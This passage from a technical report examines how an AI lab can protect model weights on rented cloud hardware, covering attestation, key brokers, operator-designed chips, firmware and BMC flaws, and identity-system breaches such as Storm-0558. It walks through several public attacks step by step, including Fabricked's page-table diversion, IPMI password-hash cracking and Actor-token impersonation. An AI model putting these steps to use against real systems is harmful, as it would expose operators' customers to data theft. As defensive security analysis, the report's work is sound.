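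The fingerprint also distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but these were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. A lab would need to distinguish thousands of GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier work suggesting this is possible, but limit their own guarantee to cooperative hosts. Their method does not protect secrets or check firmware, so a lab could use it only to catch mistakes or simple substitutions.

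### When the operator designed the chip

Google designs its TPUs and Amazon designs its Trainium chips, and each rents them out in its own data centers. The company that signs the attestation report is therefore the same one the lab is trying to guard against.

Google's most detailed public claims are about Private AI Compute, a service that runs Google's Gemini models on users' private data. Google describes a hardened TPU platform, available from the sixth TPU generation (Trillium), with security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". It says the trusted machines run only attested programs, allow no administrative access, and check each other's attestation before exchanging encrypted data. InfoQ (2025) reports that the CPU side uses a TEE based on AMD hardware.

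The security company NCC Group (2025) audited the service and concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing user data to outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". It also pointed to the proprietary hardware and the dependence on one central Google system. The Hacker News (2025) reports that NCC Group found three flaws in the attestation mechanism that could allow protocol attacks or interrupt the service, and that Google was working on them.

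Private AI Compute protects users' data in Google's own service. This does not show that an outside lab renting TPUs can get a report on them and use it to release its own weight key. A lab should ask Google for such a report and a way to check it.

Amazon does not appear to have published a comparable scheme for Trainium. It offers attestation for Nitro Enclaves, which are small isolated virtual machines without storage or a network connection. Each enclave image has one predictable measurement, so it is simple to check. An enclave has only CPUs and memory, so it could run a key broker but not a large model. Amazon also makes the hypervisor and signs the attestation report.

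An operator's signature still protects the lab against a technician or another customer who does not control the signing key, because they cannot fake the report. If the operator signs a false statement, the lab also has evidence for a later legal dispute. But the signature does not protect the lab against executives who can order the signing team to cooperate, or against a state that compels the company. Against those adversaries, the lab has only the operator's word, so it should mark the chip "trusted outright".

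An outside signer could help if it checked something the operator did not control. In June 2026 DigiCert, a company that issues internet certificates, announced it would act as an independent root of trust for Google Cloud's confidential computing, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). The announcement does not explain how DigiCert would inspect the hardware. If DigiCert only signs evidence that Google supplies, Google could still mislead it.

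Apple has taken a different route and will run some of its private AI service on Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and Nvidia, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. TheNote's *Verifiable, private AI*, a copy of a Google Cloud post, says the arrangement uses Intel TDX. Apple should therefore be able to check signatures from chip makers other than Google, its host.

An operator can have a role in attestation even when another company makes the chips. Microsoft Azure gives its confidential VMs a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that normally records what a computer has loaded. Sardar (2025) asks who owns the secret behind the virtual TPM's identity key and who signs that key. If the answer is Microsoft, a lab that relies on the virtual TPM is still trusting its operator. The lab should get the processor's own report and check that the report covers the virtual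 TPM's software and key.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing weight keys. OPAQUE designed it for labs that send weights to infrastructure their customers run. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security, in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, that it "protects the model from the customer". The same method could protect a lab from an operator.

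The lab signs the conditions for decrypting its weights, which can include GPU attestation. The key release then follows much the same steps as the one described earlier, starting with a single-use challenge and ending with a weight key that only the attested program can unwrap.

The lab can withdraw access if conditions change. This stops an uncompromised machine from getting the key again, but the lab cannot recover weights that an attacker has already copied.

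The release is a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on one GPU model, the H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps a lab confirm that the program it runs matches the published source.

Outside developers get a much weaker test. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic against artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Even if all 91 pass, a lab still has to test the exchange on the machines it plans to use.

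OPAQUE also acknowledges that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. It cites the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

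## Host firmware, management controllers and their updates

The operator installs nearly all the firmware on a rented server, and the lab's key broker can check only some of it.

### The firmware on one server

By the earlier count, each server has 30 firmware images, but a single image can contain several programs from different companies. On a server with AMD CPUs, the main board's image includes the boot firmware (UEFI or BIOS), which sets up the hardware before an operating system starts, and the firmware for the CPU's security processor.

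Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, explain who supplies each part. AMD writes and signs the security processor's firmware. The UEFI combines AMD's setup code with the board maker's own, and SEV-SNP does not check any signature on it. For a server with AMD CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, the full list looks roughly like this:

| Firmware | Writer | Signer | Installer | Covered by CPU or GPU attestation? |
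|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (UEFI) | AMD and the board maker | Board maker, if anyone | Operator | No |
| CPU security processor | AMD | AMD | Operator | Yes, by version number |
| CPU microcode | AMD | AMD | Operator | Yes, by version number |
| BMC | Server maker, often adapting a shared code base | Server maker | Operator | No |
| Network card or DPU (a network card with its own processor) | Card maker | Card maker | Operator | No |
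| GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia | Operator | Yes, by measurement |
| NVLink switches | Nvidia | Nvidia | Operator | Only if the switch sends its own report |
| Drives | Drive maker | Drive maker | Operator | No |

Many boards accept only UEFI images signed by the board maker. This can stop an outsider, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that the check is not connected to SEV-SNP. Cloud companies also often use custom boards, so the operator may control the signing key.

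When a workload runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the server's drives and network cards should handle only encrypted data. The UEFI firmware and the baseboard management controller (BMC) are more dangerous because they can change how the server starts.

### Fabricked

Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious UEFI can expose a confidential VM, even though SEV-SNP is designed to treat the UEFI as untrusted. Their attack, Fabricked, requires control of the UEFI and the hypervisor but no physical access.

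An AMD server CPU is made of several small chips. An internal network, the Infinity Fabric, connects these chips to each other, to memory and to attached devices. It uses one set of routes for memory and another for devices. The security processor sets and locks the memory routes. The UEFI sets the device routes, because these depend on what is plugged into the board, and then sends the security processor a request to lock them.

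AMD's design had two weaknesses. The security processor did not check that the device routes were locked before it started SEV-SNP. The network also compared the security processor's memory requests with the device routes first, so a device route could divert data meant for memory. The attack combines them:

1. The altered UEFI leaves out the request to lock the device routes.
2. While SEV-SNP is starting, the hypervisor adds a route that covers the page-ownership table. The security processor's writes to this table never arrive.
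3. SEV-SNP starts without an error, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.
4. The hypervisor uses its control of the table to change pages that SEV-SNP should protect, including the security processor's record of each guest.

In the first of two demonstrations, the researchers turned on debugging for a guest that had already passed attestation with debugging off. The guest's record is encrypted, so they could not set the debug flag directly, but they could change the ciphertext. Each change scrambled the decrypted data and left the flag on about half the time, so success should take about two attempts on average. Over 1,006 runs, the average was 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds per run. The guest could not detect the failed attempts, and after a successful one the host could read and write all of the guest's memory.

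In the second, they copied the measurement of a harmless guest into the record of a malicious one. The security processor then signed a report with the harmless guest's measurement. This worked every time. An operator could use it to start its own program, present the measurement that the lab's broker expects, and receive the weight key without touching the lab's real guest.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2025-54510, describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but lists fixes for three generations:

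| EPYC series | Generation | Firmware release | Minimum SNP version for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 | Zen 3 | December 2, 2025 | 29, plus a flag for this fix |
| 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | December 15, 2025 | 28 |
| 9005 | Zen 5 | November 26, 2025 | 5 |

AMD attributes the flaw to a missing check of the lock. The researchers proposed that the security processor check or set the lock itself, then rebuild its map of memory. They also wanted AMD to correct the routing, but could not tell whether that would require a new processor.

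AMD scored the flaw at only 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects a serious loss of integrity for guests but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers had read a guest's memory. A lab that prioritizes updates by score alone would have underestimated the urgency of fixing this flaw.

Intel's TDX also treats the UEFI as untrusted and relies on Intel's signed code and microcode to check the server's configuration. Schlüter and colleagues could not test whether a similar attack works on TDX because Intel does not document the routing or the check. They cite a review in which Google found no weakness of this kind but complained about the same lack of documentation.

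### How an update reaches the server

The Fabricked fix for the EPYC 9005 shows how many companies handle one update:

1. AMD writes and builds the new firmware and signs the security processor's part.
2. AMD sends a package to board and server makers.
3. Each maker combines the package with its own code and releases a BIOS version for each board.
4. The operator downloads and tests that version, then uses a fleet tool to install it on its servers, often through their BMCs.
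5. The servers restart, and their attestation reports show the new version number.

A server seller may add another round of testing. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the BIOS versions that contain AMD's fixes for the Supermicro boards the company sells, and Thomas-Krenn tests each version before offering it for download. A later AMD bulletin (2026), which covers many EPYC flaws, gives the date AMD sent each fix to manufacturers, but operators may not be able to install the fix until much later.

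A malicious or outdated version could enter at several points:

| Point | What could go wrong | What the lab could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Build | An attacker adds code before the maker signs it | Little, because the signature and version look right |
| Signing key | A thief signs malicious firmware | A measurement not on the lab's list, for firmware that the chip measures |
| Distribution | Someone replaces the file or holds back the update | A missing update, from the version number |
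| Fleet tool | The operator skips servers or installs an altered UEFI | A skipped security-processor update, but not the altered UEFI |
| Rollback | The operator reinstalls an old, genuinely signed version | An old version number, for firmware covered by attestation |

An attacker may not need the signing key if the signature check is weak, as it was for AMD's microcode. Rolling back to an old version also requires no key or forgery, because the maker signed that version.

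Even a genuine update can remove a protection. In April 2026 a Linux user, Ben Kilpatrick, noticed that his Ryzen desktop processor no longer encrypted its memory, although the BIOS setting was still on. Jacobs, in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs*, reports that the board maker MSI traced the change to a new version of AMD's setup code. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reports that after complaints AMD promised to restore the feature in a July update. The case involved consumer chips and a feature separate from SEV-SNP, but it shows why a lab should check what the processor reports about itself and not rely on the operator's record of its settings.

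### Minimum version numbers

An AMD attestation report gives a separate security version for each part of the firmware that SEV-SNP depends on, including the security processor's SNP firmware and the microcode. AMD raises the number when it wants customers to be able to reject older releases. If v_i is the version of part i and m_i is the lab's minimum, the broker's rule is:

Accept ⇔ v_i ≥ m_i for every part i

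The broker has to compare each part separately, because new microcode does not make up for old SNP firmware.

The host cannot fake a newer firmware version in the attestation report, because the chip derives its signing key from its own secret and the current version numbers. A chip running old firmware therefore signs with a different key, and AMD's certificate for that key contains the old version number. Fabricked changes a guest's measurement but not the firmware version, so a broker that requires the patched version or later should reject an unpatched machine even if the measurement is forged.

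The minimum also depends on the processor model. For Fabricked, AMD recommends at least 5 on the EPYC 9005 and at least 28 on the 9004. If a lab set the same minimum for both, it would accept unpatched 9004 servers at 5 and could reject patched 9005 servers at 28.

The version number alone doesn't always show that a flaw is fully fixed. For Fabricked on the EPYC 7003, AMD lists a flag in addition to the version. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* uses another kind of flag to show a fix for an attack that requires physical access. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* offers either new SEV firmware or a full platform package, and both also require an operating system update. Before a lab relies on the minimum version for that flaw, it should find out whether the report also shows that the operator applied the operating system update.

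### When a fix exists but the operator has not installed it

Attacks on SEV-SNP's startup continued after the fix for Fabricked. XCA's *Mior* (2026), a summary by the researchers behind the attack, describes diverting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked discarded the writes. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers believed the security processor read its data back to check it, so they used a graphics card, which could return the expected values. The attack turned on debugging in all 1,000 attempts, and in a second test it forged a guest's measurement.

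Mior also requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI. The researchers tested it on the same processor model as Fabricked and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected. They describe it as unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) presents another attack, in which the hypervisor changes the addresses of internal devices and makes the security processor write values that the attacker chose.

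AMD's SEV firmware update for the Mior attack is dated August 12, 2026. The researchers published the attack in November, but AMD did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware until December. AMD tells customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker, so a lab could know about the attack before its operator could install that update.

The lab can then either raise the broker's minimum version, which stops unpatched servers from getting the key, or keep the old minimum and release the weights to servers with a known flaw. Raising the minimum does not affect running guests, which have already decrypted the weights, so the lab has to shut them down itself.

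Suppose an operator updates 50 of the lab's 500 servers at the end of each week. The number of unpatched servers falls from 500 in the first week to 50 in the tenth, so the total is:

500 + 450 + … + 50 = 2,750 server-weeks

If the lab refuses to use unpatched servers, it loses 2,750 of 5,000 server-weeks, or 55% of its capacity over the ten weeks, and if it keeps using them, it is exposed for that same amount of time. An operator that updated 250 servers a week would reduce the lost or exposed time to 750 server-weeks.

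An outside intruder may reach only a few servers, so the risk from intruders falls as the operator patches more of the cluster. A malicious operator needs just one unpatched server with the weights on it, so patching 499 out of 500 servers gives the lab little protection. A lab that fears its operator has to keep the weights off every unpatched server, though it could still use those servers for a less valuable model.

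The operator can also learn of a flaw before the public does. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on August 3, 2025, and AMD published its advisory on April 14, 2026, 139 days after releasing the EPYC 9005 firmware. The researchers acknowledge that cloud providers must hear about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though these providers may be the attackers.

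### Flaws in management controllers

Fabricked and Mior both require a malicious UEFI, which an intruder could install through the BMC. BMCs have a poor security record.

AMI sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC, which many server makers adapt. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity that let an attacker bypass the login on MegaRAC's management interface. The attacker could then take over the BMC, rewrite the server's firmware or keep the server from running. Affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. AMI has released a fix, but a server remains vulnerable until its maker adds the fix to its own firmware and the operator installs it.

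A BMC is supposed to check an update's signature before installing it, but on some Supermicro boards an attacker could bypass the check. The update file contained a map of the regions the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that map. An attacker could point the check at an untouched copy of the original firmware and put altered code where the BMC would run it. Supermicro fixed the first such flaw, CVE-2024-10237, in January 2025. In September the security company Binarly disclosed a way around the fix, CVE-2025-7937, and a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198. Supermicro released further updates. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit these flaws.

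Administrator access to a BMC can be easy to get. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet that answered IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers. Before login, two-thirds of them returned a value calculated from an account's password. An attacker can test guesses against that value on their own computer, so the BMC never records a failed login. The weakness is part of the IPMI 2.0 specification, and no patch can remove it without breaking the protocol.

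Lava could recover the passwords behind more than 30% of the returned hashes by using word lists or factory formats. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Supermicro's factory passwords are ten capital letters, which gives about 141 trillion (26^10) combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. It recovered factory passwords from two servers at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU machines, and the company closed the exposure.

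BMCs need to be hidden from the internet, but that alone does not secure them. In August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 BMC flaws, most of them unpatched, in products from eight vendors. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, the new flaws raised the share of BMCs on internal networks that an attacker could get into without cracking a password from about 12% to about a third. Several of the flaws let an attacker with no password run code on the server itself. The affected software includes OpenBMC, an open-source project that Supermicro's newest servers use. The OpenBMC flaws let attackers bypass authentication and gain higher privileges, according to runZero's own account, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026).

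### Firmware left by an earlier tenant

A customer who rents a bare-metal server can often send commands to its BMC from the operating system. If the operator has not blocked that route, the customer could leave behind the kind of lasting firmware change that Guo and Tomlinson warn about.

Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 on a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud. Its researchers made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, added a user account and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded that it would reinstall the factory firmware on every BMC before giving a server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the latest version. Reinstalling it regardless of the reported version matters because an attacker can make altered firmware report any version.

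Reflashing can also fail if the BMC installs its own update, because malicious firmware could report success and keep itself in place. It is safer to write to the memory chip from outside the BMC, or to use a separate security chip to check the result. The operator should do the same for the UEFI, network cards and drives wherever the hardware allows it.

The next tenant of a server may be attacked over the network even if that server is clean. According to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*, bare-metal GPU customers may share the operator's management network, so an attacker could use one compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) to reach servers rented by others.

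### What the lab can enforce

The lab can directly control a few things through the key broker, but it needs a contract and evidence from the operator for the rest.

| Measure | Who carries it out | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reject old CPU and GPU firmware | Lab | Attestation must cover that firmware |
| Accept only approved GPU measurements | Lab | The lab must update its list with each release |
| Remove weights from unpatched servers | Lab | The lab loses capacity |
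| Install firmware updates | Operator | The lab can set a deadline but cannot install them itself |
| Reflash boards and BMCs between tenants | Operator | The lab usually sees only logs or an auditor's report |
| Inspect BMC, drive and network card firmware | Operator or maker | The CPU and GPU reports do not cover it |

A useful contract would set a deadline for security updates, require the operator to warn the lab about delays, and let the lab stop paying for servers that don't meet the new minimum version. Without the last term, the lab would still pay for unpatched servers it refuses to use, which would give it a reason to delay refusing them.

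How the lab marks the UEFI and BMC in its inventory should depend on which attackers it expects. SEV-SNP is designed so that the lab doesn't have to trust either one on a fully patched server, and a lab worried about ordinary criminals could reasonably accept that. But researchers have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP's startup by controlling software that the design treats as untrusted. A lab that expects attacks from a state or the operator itself should mark both "trusted outright", because another flaw of this kind could expose the weights, and attestation would not reveal the altered firmware.

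## Cloud control planes, identity systems and cluster schedulers

Attacking a server through its firmware takes rare skill, but someone who controls the operator's identity and provisioning systems can often steal the lab's model weights with ordinary commands, without attacking the hypervisor. The operator's systems then treat the theft as the lab's own activity because they identify the lab only by its account.

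### From a login to the decrypted weights

An identity provider is a system that checks who someone is and issues a token, a signed statement that other services accept as proof. On Microsoft Azure this system is Entra ID, and each customer has its own directory of accounts in it. If a lab uses ordinary virtual machines and Azure's own key service, the chain from a login to the weights looks like this:

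1. Entra ID signs a token for an account, which may belong to an engineer or a program.
2. Azure looks up the account's roles, which determine what it may do.
3. With the right role, the account can start a machine, attach a disk or change who may use a key.
4. The key service checks the token and its own policy, then decrypts the weight key.
5. The machine uses that key to decrypt the weights into memory.

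Each step relies on the one before, so whoever controls the first can usually reach the last. According to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, Entra ID and Azure resources are secured separately, and a role in one grants no access to the other. But a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, can turn on a setting that lets them assign roles in every Azure subscription linked to the directory. They can then give themselves whatever role they need at step 3.

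A lab can sign its staff in through its own identity system, but the operator's services still act on tokens that the operator's system issues or accepts. An administrator there has several routes to the weights:

| Action | Why it can expose the weights |
|---|---|
| Issue a token in the lab's name | The key service takes the holder for the lab |
| Attach the lab's disk to another machine | If the operator's storage system encrypts the disk, it also decrypts it for the new machine |
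| Change the key policy | The new policy admits the attacker's account |
| Replace the image that the lab's servers start from | The lab's own servers load the weights into an altered program |
| Start a machine under the lab's name | The machine can request the key as the lab's other servers do |

An attacker who already has an administrator's powers can do any of these without a software flaw. In two cases at Microsoft, flaws in the identity system let outsiders without such powers impersonate other people.

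### The stolen signing key of 2023

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to China, read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group used a Microsoft signing key made in 2016 to sign its own authentication tokens. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents.

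Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until this caused a large outage in 2021, then stopped replacing them altogether. It also had no alert for keys that were too old.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing consumer and enterprise keys through one service, but had not properly updated the software libraries that were supposed to distinguish them. As a result, enterprise email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and the group could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

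The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive license. Microsoft then examined 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, but it soon realized it had found no dump containing the key. It corrected the statement in March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

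The Board describes access to email, so any effect on hosted AI models is an inference. A lab that used Exchange Online could have had its mail stolen, along with any passwords or keys its staff had emailed each other. The security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could sign tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft first reported, but the Board does not report that it worked for Azure's virtual machines or key service. A thief with a key that those services accepted could have posed as the lab's deployment account and requested the weight key.

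Other clouds had designs that limit the damage from such a theft. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching record. Amazon derives separate signing keys for each customer's users, and each signature authorizes only one action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. These designs make one stolen key less useful to an outsider, but they do little against the operator, because it runs the database and the software that checks signatures.

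The Board also recommended that customers get logs of all access to their data, including the operator's access, and that the operator keep these logs for at least six months. Nvidia's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for companies that run GPU clouds, asks for only 30 days and says platform operators must be able to see the logs, but doesn't mention tenants. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so 30 days of logs could miss the start of a similar intrusion. A lab should negotiate longer retention and copy the logs to its own systems as they arrive.

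### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

In July 2025 a security researcher found a way to act as any user in almost any company's Entra ID directory. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the two weaknesses that made this possible. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of a customer's users, and an old interface for managing directories did not properly check which customer's directory such a token came from. The researcher could therefore use a token from a test directory to pose as a Global Administrator in another company's directory.

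Customers had almost no defense. Actor tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and they bypassed the rules customers set for logins. Microsoft did not log their creation. An attacker could read a directory without leaving a trace. Changes usually left a record, but a real administrator appeared to have made them. The researcher thinks Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys.

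Microsoft released a fix three days after the report and found no sign of abuse in its internal data. It rated the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, 10 out of 10 for severity. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, marks the flaw as affecting only a hosted service, so customers had nothing to patch.

This flaw was more dangerous to a lab than the stolen key. The researcher notes that a false Global Administrator could have taken full control of a customer's Azure resources. By inference, the attacker could then have given themselves a role over the lab's key service, started a machine, and decrypted a copy of the weights. The lab might have seen the changes in its logs, but perhaps too late, since copying a 1 TB model can take under two minutes. If the lab had kept the weight key in a broker outside Azure that checked attestation, the attacker could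 still have deleted its machines and copied its encrypted disks, but a role in Azure would not have given them the key.

In both cases Microsoft's software accepted a validly signed credential for accounts outside the group it was meant for. A lab cannot inspect or repair that software, so it should mark the operator's identity system "trusted outright" wherever a token alone can release the key.

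### What a scheduler's administrator can do to a job

Schedulers such as Kubernetes give an administrator another way to access the lab's workloads. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of containers that share a server and can share files. Its control plane assigns pods to servers, and an ordinary server can't reject them. Anyone who controls the control plane can add a container to the lab's pod, replace the model server's image, or open a session inside a running container. Kubernetes can also store passwords and keys, but its central server can always read them in plaintext.

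Slurm, which many training clusters use, usually starts jobs directly on a server's operating system. A program on each server receives instructions from a central controller, and it normally runs with full privileges so that it can start jobs under any user's account. Administrators can also set scripts to run with the same privileges before and after each job. An operator who controls Slurm can therefore read a job's files and memory.

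Confidential VMs do not solve this problem if the operator's scheduler still controls the jobs inside them. A lab can avoid it by running its own Slurm or Kubernetes, including the controller, inside confidential VMs. The operator then starts and stops whole VMs but does not control the jobs in them. A lab that uses a managed Kubernetes service cannot do this, because the cloud provider runs the control plane.

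### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that lets an untrusted Kubernetes control plane schedule pods without being able to read them. It runs each pod in its own small confidential VM. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Nvidia GPUs. The VM downloads and unpacks the container image inside its encrypted memory, so the host cannot read or alter the program. An agent in the VM then requests the key that decrypts the model weights from an external key broker.

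Nvidia claims that administrators' debugging tools cannot expose what is inside the VM. That is true only if a policy inside the VM refuses the remote sessions that Schambach and colleagues warned about, and the VM's measurement covers that policy so that the operator cannot swap it for a weaker one. Applications must also encrypt their own network connections and storage.

### C8s

In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) extend this approach to whole clusters, including those on managed Kubernetes services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They work for Confidential.ai, the vendor developing the system. By default, each pod runs in its own confidential VM. A central service, also in a confidential VM, checks each pod's attestation and issues it a certificate that lasts for hours. Pods accept connections only from other pods with these certificates.

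A measurement taken when a pod starts does not cover the container image, because the pod downloads the image afterwards. C8s solves this by including either a list of approved images or the lab's public key in the measured configuration. With a public key, the pod runs only images the lab has signed, so the lab can release a new version without changing the configuration.

| Action by whoever runs Kubernetes | Ordinary cluster | C8s |
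|---|---|---|
| Add a container to the lab's pod | It runs beside the model | The pod refuses images the lab has not approved |
| Read stored keys | Possible | The weight key reaches only attested memory |
| Add a server to the cluster | It can receive jobs and their keys | It gets no certificate without valid attestation |
| Read traffic between pods | Possible unless the lab encrypts it | Sees only ciphertext |
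| Stop a job or refuse to place it | Possible | Possible |

Asad and colleagues trust the chip makers, the hardware and its firmware, the code inside the TEEs, and the central certificate service. They treat the hypervisor, BIOS, storage, network, Kubernetes control plane and privileged administrators as untrusted. Fabricked and Mior both broke the assumption that the BIOS can safely be left untrusted.

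With these designs, the lab must also trust whoever houses the machines not to attack them physically. In a public cloud this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the lab trusts one part of the company and distrusts another. This makes sense if the lab fears a rogue administrator or an outside intruder, but not if it fears an executive in charge of both parts.

The design has the cluster's operator check the certificate service by hand when it first starts and sign the list of approved programs. The lab also has to take over these tasks, because a hosting company that did both could approve a program that copies the weights.

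C8s can deliver the weight key in two ways. In the recommended one, the lab's own service wraps the key for the attested pod, and the certificate service passes on the ciphertext. In the fallback, for customers whose key service cannot wrap keys for individual pods, the certificate service receives the plaintext key and forwards it, so an attacker inside the certificate service could read every key that passes through. A lab should use the first method for its weights.

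The C8s paper has no benchmarks, but it estimates that each pod needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory, which is trivial compared with a 1 TB model. If the cloud has to create a new confidential VM for each pod, startup takes tens of seconds longer, compared with about 13 seconds to load the weights in the earlier example. Each pod also needs whole GPUs or whole hardware partitions of them, but a large model would use the whole server anyway.

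The overhead of encrypting traffic between servers could matter more, and nobody appears to have measured it for C8s. The encryption layer intercepts only TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, so a training job that uses faster GPU networking would need separate protection. Asad and colleagues report that few workloads use the image-approval methods today, so a lab would be an early user.

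### Where to keep the weight key

Suppose an intruder has taken over one of the operator's control plane administrator accounts. The intruder can issue tokens, change policies and start machines in the lab's name, but cannot break the TEE or forge its attestation reports. The consequences depend mostly on where the lab keeps the key that decrypts its model weights.

In the simplest arrangement, the operator's key service holds a master key in a hardware security module and uses it to decrypt the key that encrypts the model weights. The master key never leaves the module, but the module will decrypt the weight key for any account that the access policy allows. An intruder who can add an account to the policy, or issue a token for one already in it, can therefore obtain the weight key.

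The lab can add attestation conditions so that the key service releases the weight key only to an approved program in a TEE, which means a stolen token alone is not enough to get the key. But the operator stores and enforces the policy containing these conditions, and an intruder who can edit the policy can remove them. Some services let a customer lock the policy permanently, so the intruder would have to alter the key service itself. That is harder for one administrator but possible for an executive who controls the right teams.

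Bartock and colleagues separate the service that checks attestation from the "relying party", which uses the result to decide what a machine may receive. An operator that runs the relying party can change that decision even when the attestation is sound. The lab becomes the relying party if it runs its own broker outside the cluster.

| Intruder's action | Operator's key service | Same, with attestation conditions | Lab's own broker |
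|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a token in the lab's name | Gets the key | Refused | Refused |
| Change the key policy | Gets the key | Gets the key unless the lab locked the policy | Cannot reach the policy |
| Start an altered image | Gets the key | Refused | Refused |
| Start the approved image on an unexpected server | Gets the key | Approved program gets the key | Refused if the chip is not on the lab's list |
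| Cut off access to the key | Possible | Possible | Possible, by blocking the network |

The lab's own broker protects the key only if it is separate from the operator's systems. If the lab's engineers log in to the broker through the operator's identity system, the intruder can log in as one of them and change the broker's rules. A broker on another company's cloud adds that company's control plane to the TCB unless the broker also runs in a TEE whose secrets the lab controls. The lab must also protect the broker from its own staff, for example by requiring two people to approve each change.

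Some clouds let a customer keep the master key on its own machines, and the cloud's key service sends them a request for each decryption. This gives the lab its own log of the requests and a way to cut off access. Without attestation, though, the lab's machines cannot distinguish an intruder's request from a legitimate one.

Running a broker takes little computing power. Checking a TDX report took 0.34 seconds in the measurements quoted earlier, so one processor core could check the CPU reports of all 500 servers in under three minutes after a complete restart. Keeping the broker available is harder, and a server that restarts while the broker is down cannot load the model.

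### What the control plane can still do

A lab that fears its operator has more to worry about than outages, even though Asad and colleagues say that a compromised control plane can only deny service, for example by stopping machines or cutting off their network.

The control plane assigns each job to a server. It can place the lab's model on a server that someone has prepared for a physical attack, or beside a hostile customer who is attempting a side-channel attack. The lab's list of approved chips keeps out unknown machines, but the operator can still choose any server whose chips are on the list.

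The operator also sees traffic metadata, including who connects, when, and how much data passes. If the service streams its output token by token, packet sizes and timing can reveal the length of an answer. C8s can route requests through a relay that hides users' addresses from the cluster, but the operator can still measure how busy the model is.

The operator holds the disks, so it can restore an old copy of anything on them, including a version of the lab's serving program that may have a flaw the lab has since fixed. The lab's broker should therefore remove old versions from its approved list as soon as their replacements work. The broker should also store the list's version number, because otherwise someone could restore an old signed list.

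An operator can also ignore an order to delete a machine. It could pause a confidential VM and keep the encrypted memory, with the weights inside, until someone finds a processor flaw that exposes it. The lab can program the VM to erase the weights if it loses contact with the broker for an hour, but a paused VM cannot run that check. If an operator is slow to confirm a deletion, the lab should assume the machine still holds the weights.

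## Operator staff access and how claims of no access are checked

When an operator promises that its staff will not look at a customer's data, it may mean that it forbids access, that it requires approval for access and logs each use, or that it has built a system with no mechanism for access.

| Arrangement | What stops an employee | What the lab can see | Who could still read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
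| Access is forbidden | Contracts, company rules and the risk of dismissal | Whatever the operator reports | Any employee with the technical means who breaks the rules |
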